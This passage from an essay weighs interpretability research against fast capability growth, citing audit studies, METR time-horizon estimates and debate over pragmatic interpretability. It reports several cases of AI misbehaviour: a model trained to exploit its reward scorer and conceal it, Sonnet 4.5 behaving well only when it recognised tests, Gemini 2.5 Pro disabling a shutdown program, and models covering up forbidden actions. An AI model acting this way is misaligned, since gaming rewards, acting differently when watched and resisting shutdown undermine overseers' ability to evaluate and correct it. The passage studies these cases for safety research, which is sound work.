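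Their best answer to this objection was an indirect test. They could not observe whether Opus 4.6 believed it was being evaluated, but they could create situations that should have made this belief more or less likely. They read explanations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any explanation referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. They flagged 4% of transcripts from ordinary coding sessions. Rewriting the evaluation questions to look more realistic lowered the share of flagged transcripts or left it unchanged.

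These changes went in the right direction, which is hard to explain if the verbaliser was making things up. The exact percentages are much less informative. With 50 explanations per transcript, a verbaliser that wrongly mentioned an evaluation once in every thousand explanations would cause about 5% of transcripts to be flagged (1 − 0.999⁵⁰ = 0.049). On the one evaluation where the model often wrote that it suspected a test, the explanations mentioned this suspicion less often than the model's own text did.

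The tool also helped AI agents investigate a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic had trained this model to exploit flaws in the program that scored its replies, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. Agents that could read the explanations sometimes worked out the underlying cause of this behaviour without seeing any training data, while sparse autoencoders gave no reliable help. However, the researchers had extended an earlier study's grading rules to give credit for evidence found inside the model, which may have favoured the new tool.

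The amount of text the method must generate limits how widely it can be used. Each explanation is about 500 tokens long and covers a single token of the original, so explaining every token becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. AI agents do most of their work in sessions that can be much longer than that, so an auditor has to choose which parts to explain before knowing what is in them.

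## 2023–2026: explanation research beside faster capability research

Natural-language autoencoders are expensive to run, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that Anthropic used them in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing the model in early 2026. For earlier networks, the main explanation usually appeared after the release, sometimes years after. Explanations now arrive much sooner, but it is hard to show that they cover a larger part of each model. The dates therefore only partly support the conclusion, which many people have drawn, that explanation research is falling behind capability research, the work that makes AI systems able to do more.

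### From release to explanation

Researchers have studied these four networks unusually closely:

| Network | Released | Main study | Delay | How much the study explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | September 2014 | March 2020 | 5½ years | A few circuits, such as the curve detectors. Almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret |
| GPT-2 small | February 2019 | November 2022 | 3¾ years | One task, using 26 of the model's 144 attention heads |
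| Claude 3 Sonnet | March 2024 | May 2024 | 2½ months | Up to 34 million internal features, all from one layer |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | November 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | Satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried |

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Kevin Wang and colleagues (2022) explained how GPT-2 small, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Their explanation centers on attention heads, the units that move information from one word's position to another. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others use this to direct attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name, "Mary", to the output. The explanation was unusually complete for a language model's behavior, but it covered only one kind of sentence.

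The delay fell from more than five years to a few months, partly because different people did the work. Outsiders studied InceptionV1 and GPT-2 small, while Anthropic studied its own models and could start before their release. The delays also depend on which study counts as the main one. *Feature Visualization* discussed single neurons in InceptionV1 in 2017, and using that article instead would cut InceptionV1's delay to about three years.

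The last column shows no similar improvement. Its entries have no common unit, so nobody can say whether Anthropic's researchers understood Claude 3.5 Haiku better than Wang and colleagues understood GPT-2 small. Each study covered a small part of its network, which the researchers chose themselves.

A company may also replace a model soon after explaining some of it. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, a month after publishing the internal features of Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers can sometimes still learn a lot by studying the older model. In November 2025, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude 3.5 Haiku, released a year earlier, to study how a model withholds an answer. They gave it 129 questions with two options each, and it got all of them right. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, its accuracy fell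 to 48.1%.

The researchers traced the drop in accuracy to attention. Features that detect harm interacted with a refusal feature, and this reduced the model's attention to the correct option. Suppressing the refusal feature alone brought accuracy back up to 93%. Circuit tracing had been unable to explain why a model attends to one word and not another, so the extra months spent studying an old model partly filled that gap. But Anthropic had already released Claude Haiku 4.5, and the experiment did not test whether the newer model withholds answers in the same way.

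That matters less if the two models are alike. *Zoom In* suggested in 2020 that similar features and circuits form in different networks. If they do, much of an explanation will still apply after a company replaces the model; otherwise researchers have to start again each time.

### Tenfold growth in a year

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has a widely used measure of how fast capabilities grow. Its time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. If it doubles every d months, then over t months it grows by a factor of

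2^(t/d)

If the length of tasks that models can do doubles every 3.6 months, then by the time a team published a year-long study, new models could do tasks about ten times as long (2^(12/3.6)) as the best model available when the study began. This factor depends heavily on both the study's length and the doubling time. METR (2026) notes that its original data, for 2019 to 2025, had a doubling time of about seven months.

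| Length of the study | Growth if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2½ months | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 5 months | 2.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times |

The tenfold figure illustrates the gap between the two kinds of research but does not measure it, because there is no comparable scale for explanation. A model that can do tasks ten times as long is also not necessarily ten times harder to explain, since it might have the same design and a similar size but better training.

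The time horizon is also an uncertain measure of capability itself. For the version of the test published in January 2026, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the other times. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

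Growth may also be slower in ordinary work than on METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's results with OpenAI's and Google's data from their own work. The estimated length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the estimates predicted. Some of these doubts could shrink the factor of ten considerably, but none suggests that capabilities stop growing while researchers study a model.

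### Why capability research moves faster

New model designs are one cause, because they can make explanation tools obsolete. Grad-CAM needs the grids of activations in a convolutional network, which standard language models do not have. The transcoders used in circuit tracing work only for the model they were trained on. If GPT-6 Astra runs activations through the same layers several times, as reports suggest, a circuit diagram for it would have to distinguish between the passes.

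But some new designs make networks easier to explain. Cammarata found that changes meant to help deep layers learn made InceptionV1's last layer readable. He reports similar results for language models with and without mixture-of-experts layers, including some with trillions of parameters. testingthewaters expects at least some of this work to carry over to the laboratories' secret designs, perhaps until fully recurrent models become standard. New designs therefore take researchers time to study, but they do not make each generation harder to understand than the last.

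Restricted access is a clearer obstacle for outsiders. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups would assess its models and safeguards. The groups, which include Cammarata's employer, Goodfire, work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules about what they may publish and when. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that they don't provide the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

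Even outsiders who see the evidence may be unable to share it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help competing developers move faster.

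The research institute Ai2 publishes its models along with the data and methods it uses in the later stages of training. Goodfire used this material to trace unwanted behaviour back to individual training examples and to test fixes aimed at those examples, which it could not have done with the finished weights alone. Still, lack of access cannot fully explain the delays. The weights of GPT-2 small were public from early 2019, but the study of how it completes names came out almost four years later.

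Explanation methods can also take too many resources for people who do have access to a model. Explaining every token in a 200,000-token agent session with a natural-language autoencoder would take about 100 million tokens. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found methods that look inside the network resource-intensive to apply to Google's own Gemini 2.5 Pro, and began an investigation by reading the model's chain of thought instead.

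*Reverse engineering*, part of an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on reverse-engineering networks. *Other interpretability*, from the same review, estimates 30 to 60 for other interpretability work. These are rough guesses, and the two groups may overlap, but they suggest the field is small.

Explainable AI as a whole is much larger. Suh and colleagues found more than 18,000 papers on it, but much of that work is on other kinds of system. Of the recent conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 46% had applications in computer vision and 26% in language. Funding is also becoming easier to find. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*. Altman spoke to Goodfire several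 times in 2026, while his staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's models had caused security breaches.

The last cause is that capability researchers can usually tell whether they have succeeded, for example by running a program's tests or checking a mathematical answer. Developers can also use such checks to train models through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Explanation researchers have no equivalent check, because nobody has the correct explanation of a large model to compare theirs with.

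Google DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) suggests that this cause matters a great deal. The team had a leading laboratory's models and computers, and spent much of 2024 on SAEs. At first it tried to improve how well they scored on reconstructing activations with few internal features. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, Nanda says that he learned little in the first half of 2024. The scores could improve without showing whether SAEs were useful. More staff or computing power would have improved the scores faster, but would not have fixed that problem.

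### A goal for 2027

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a race between interpretability and the growing intelligence of models. He set a goal for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also supported limits on exports of advanced chips to China, partly because a larger American lead could give this research more time.

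It will be hard to tell whether Anthropic has met the goal, because knowing that a tool detects most of a model's problems requires a list of all of them. Researchers can plant problems and count how many an auditor finds, as Anthropic did with the model that put chocolate in recipes. But researchers can only plant problems they have already thought of, and the experiments on hidden cues in image classifiers suggest that such problems are easier to find.

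### Google DeepMind turns to proxy tasks

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had stopped aiming for near-complete reverse-engineering of neural networks. It would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of very capable AI and measure progress on proxy tasks testable on today's models.

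Their main example came from Anthropic. Its tests for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against what the developers intend, had found none at all in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers took the model's activations for a prompt saying that it was in a test and for one saying that it was talking to a real user. In simplified form, they calculated

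v = h(test) − h(real user)

and subtracted v from the model's activations during the evaluation. Suppose that the two prompts produce activations of (3, 1) and (1, 1), so that v is (2, 0). Activations of (2.5, 4) then become (0.5, 4), which removes most of the "test" signal and leaves the rest alone. With this change, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in about 8% of cases.

The subtraction showed that the perfect score was misleading, which was what Anthropic most needed to know before releasing the model. The 8% is only a rough estimate of how the model would behave with real users, because the subtraction only partly removed its awareness of the tests and may have had other effects. Despite years of work on SAEs, they did no better than this simple subtraction.

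In another example, the team investigated a model's behaviour without looking inside it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems on a computer when it learned that the computer would shut down before the work was finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown program, even when told to allow the shutdown, which could look like self-preservation. The researchers read its chain of thought, which suggested that the model was confused about which of two instructions took priority. When they told it that allowing the shutdown came first, it always complied. Clarifying the instructions was essential because it tested whether the apparent confusion had caused the behaviour.

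Nanda and colleagues drew practical rules from such cases. Researchers should try simple methods before complicated ones and compare the results. They may explore out of curiosity, but should check after about two weeks whether they have found anything that helps with a measurable task. Nanda and colleagues also warned that a proxy task can mislead. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a test and miss every lie that a careful model tells.

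### Anthropic's shorter horizon

Anthropic's team moved in a similar direction a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team had aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. By December 2026 it was concentrating on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including detecting misaligned intentions that a model does not write down and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continued some basic research on how models think and generalise.

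Lindsey's reasons come mostly from advances in capabilities. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what it writes reveals less. Claude and other AI models had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators wanted to know what a model was "thinking" when it did such things, and they could not wait for a complete theory of neural networks.

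Even the shorter schedule is slow compared with capability research. If the time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about threefold in 6 months and 32-fold in 18. A tool designed for the models of December 2026 might have to work on very different ones by the time it was ready. This favours tools that people can quickly retrain for a new model over detailed diagrams of an old one.

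### Objections to the pragmatic approach

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, objected to the reasoning behind DeepMind's change. He argued that people who choose projects by their expected impact, especially their impact within ten years, will tend to miss the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all before they had worked them out. Ngo thought that much of AI safety had settled for small improvements and no longer tried to understand intelligence. He considered pragmatic interpretability a step towards the same problem, though more principled than most of the work he was criticising.

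Others replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that these could substantially reduce the risks from AI. One person pointed out that the kind of curiosity Ngo was defending had also driven the development of AI itself. Ngo answered that the early AI researchers had been trying to understand thought, and that deep learning researchers had put this aside in favour of results that were easier to measure. He admitted that it is easy to fit such a theory to events afterwards.

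Nanda and colleagues had partly conceded Ngo's point in advance. They wrote that undirected research might produce the most important insights, that their own team disagreed about how much of it to do, and that some of the field should continue with it. But they claimed that too many researchers already preferred it. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much of the field should do undirected research, which is hard to settle because nobody can count the discoveries that a two-week limit prevents. The pragmatists do have a good argument from SAEs, because their own researchers had pursued an appealing idea for months without finding out whether it worked.

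Other critics think that pragmatic interpretability combines the disadvantages of two approaches. Its researchers do the extra work of looking inside a model, but they have to outperform simpler methods that skip this work. In their view, a project that teaches people something about the model does not survive unless it also improves a score. These critics cite natural-language autoencoders, whose explanations may describe thoughts that the model never had. The explanations therefore do not provide real understanding and may be unsafe to rely on.

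The risk is real, but the example is a better reason not to trust the explanations than not to use them. The explanations that mentioned Russian led researchers to faulty training examples, and the researchers could check this finding without the tool. Proxy tasks can also test understanding directly. In one experiment described by Nanda and colleagues, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who did not know the goal tried to discover it. A team that finds the goal has understood something about the model and has a measurable result.

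Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks the original aim was misguided. In 2021 he left interpretability out of a list of important problems in machine learning safety, and in 2025 he co-wrote *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. It argues that large networks are complex systems, which people cannot expect to reduce to simple mechanisms. He welcomed DeepMind's announcement, but said the outcome had been foreseeable and the field should ask why it had backed one approach for so long.

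Two of the best-equipped teams have moved away from complete reverse-engineering, which supports part of Hendrycks's view. But they did so because they judged other work more useful in the time available, and that does not prove the original goal is impossible. DeepMind's team said it could not rule out success with more time and investment, and Cammarata's work has made him more hopeful about it. If Hendrycks is right, more time would not help, and the gap between explanation and capability research would be the wrong thing to worry about.

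### Whether foundations can wait

DeepMind's team responded to the lack of a good measure by choosing tasks. Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to agree first on what explanations are for and how to test them. They mainly criticize methods that claim to help particular users, not research on a network's internals for scientific understanding, and they do not call for a pause in developing methods. They also reply to three reasons for leaving the foundations until later.

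One objection to building theoretical foundations for explainable AI is that the field may be too immature. Models change quickly and many explanation methods are broken, so it could be better to discard them and try new ones than to build a theory on them. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that foundations could be clear goals and tests that would also apply to future methods, not only theorems about existing ones. This answers the problem of changing models well, because a well-chosen test can outlast the models that researchers first used it on.

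Another reason is that new methods can help practitioners now, whereas foundational work may take years. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that good foundations would prevent wasted effort and lead to larger advances in the long run. That may be true, but they don't estimate how long it would take. A hospital that has to check a model this year may reasonably prefer an imperfect tool, provided it tests the tool on its own problem.

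Moshkovitz and colleagues think that trying out more methods is unlikely to produce agreement about explanations. The strongest reason to expect otherwise is that deep learning methods worked long before anyone had a good theory of why. But they argue that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because everyone could see predictions becoming more accurate. Explanation research has no such signal, so more methods would probably add to the confusion.

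The history of SAEs supports this reply, since researchers spent months improving them by a measure that indicated little about their value. It also suggests a compromise. DeepMind's team gave SAEs lower priority without first defining explanation, because it needed only tasks on which a method could fail. Such tasks provide part of the missing signal, but researchers still have to argue that success on them would matter for the real goal. Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to answer this sort of foundational question first.

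### Whether AI agents can speed up explanation research

AI agents might help explanation research catch up, and they already do some of the work. Tigges and colleagues relied on them to describe neurons. Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent to choose neurons for safety tasks, based on the texts that activated each neuron, automated descriptions and Jacobian lens readings. The chosen neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models. Agents address the problem of scale, because no team of people could describe hundreds of thousands of neurons one by one for every new model.

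Capability research also offers encouraging evidence of what agents can do. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's study of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. Some of the skills used in capability research, such as writing code and running experiments, are also useful for explaining models.

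But agents are weaker at the hardest part of explanation research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding whether an explanation is any good requires similar judgement. An agent can easily test whether a description predicts a neuron's activation, but someone has to notice that a description could pass this test on a network that has learned nothing.

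Without that judgement, agents could produce false explanations faster. Méloux and colleagues argue that the field is already prone to false discoveries and to results that vary a lot or fail to generalise. Suppose an agent tests 1,000 wrong ideas about a network and accepts any result that would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. It would report about 50 false discoveries. A stricter threshold would remove nearly all of them, but would not help if the test measured the wrong thing.

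Agents would also have to help explanation research more than they help capability research. If they made both twice as fast, a study that now takes a year would take six months, but the time horizon would double every 1.8 months instead of every 3.6. The time horizon would again grow by a factor of about 10 during the study (2^(6/1.8)). So far, agents have improved fastest at tasks whose answers a computer can check, and capability research has many more of those.
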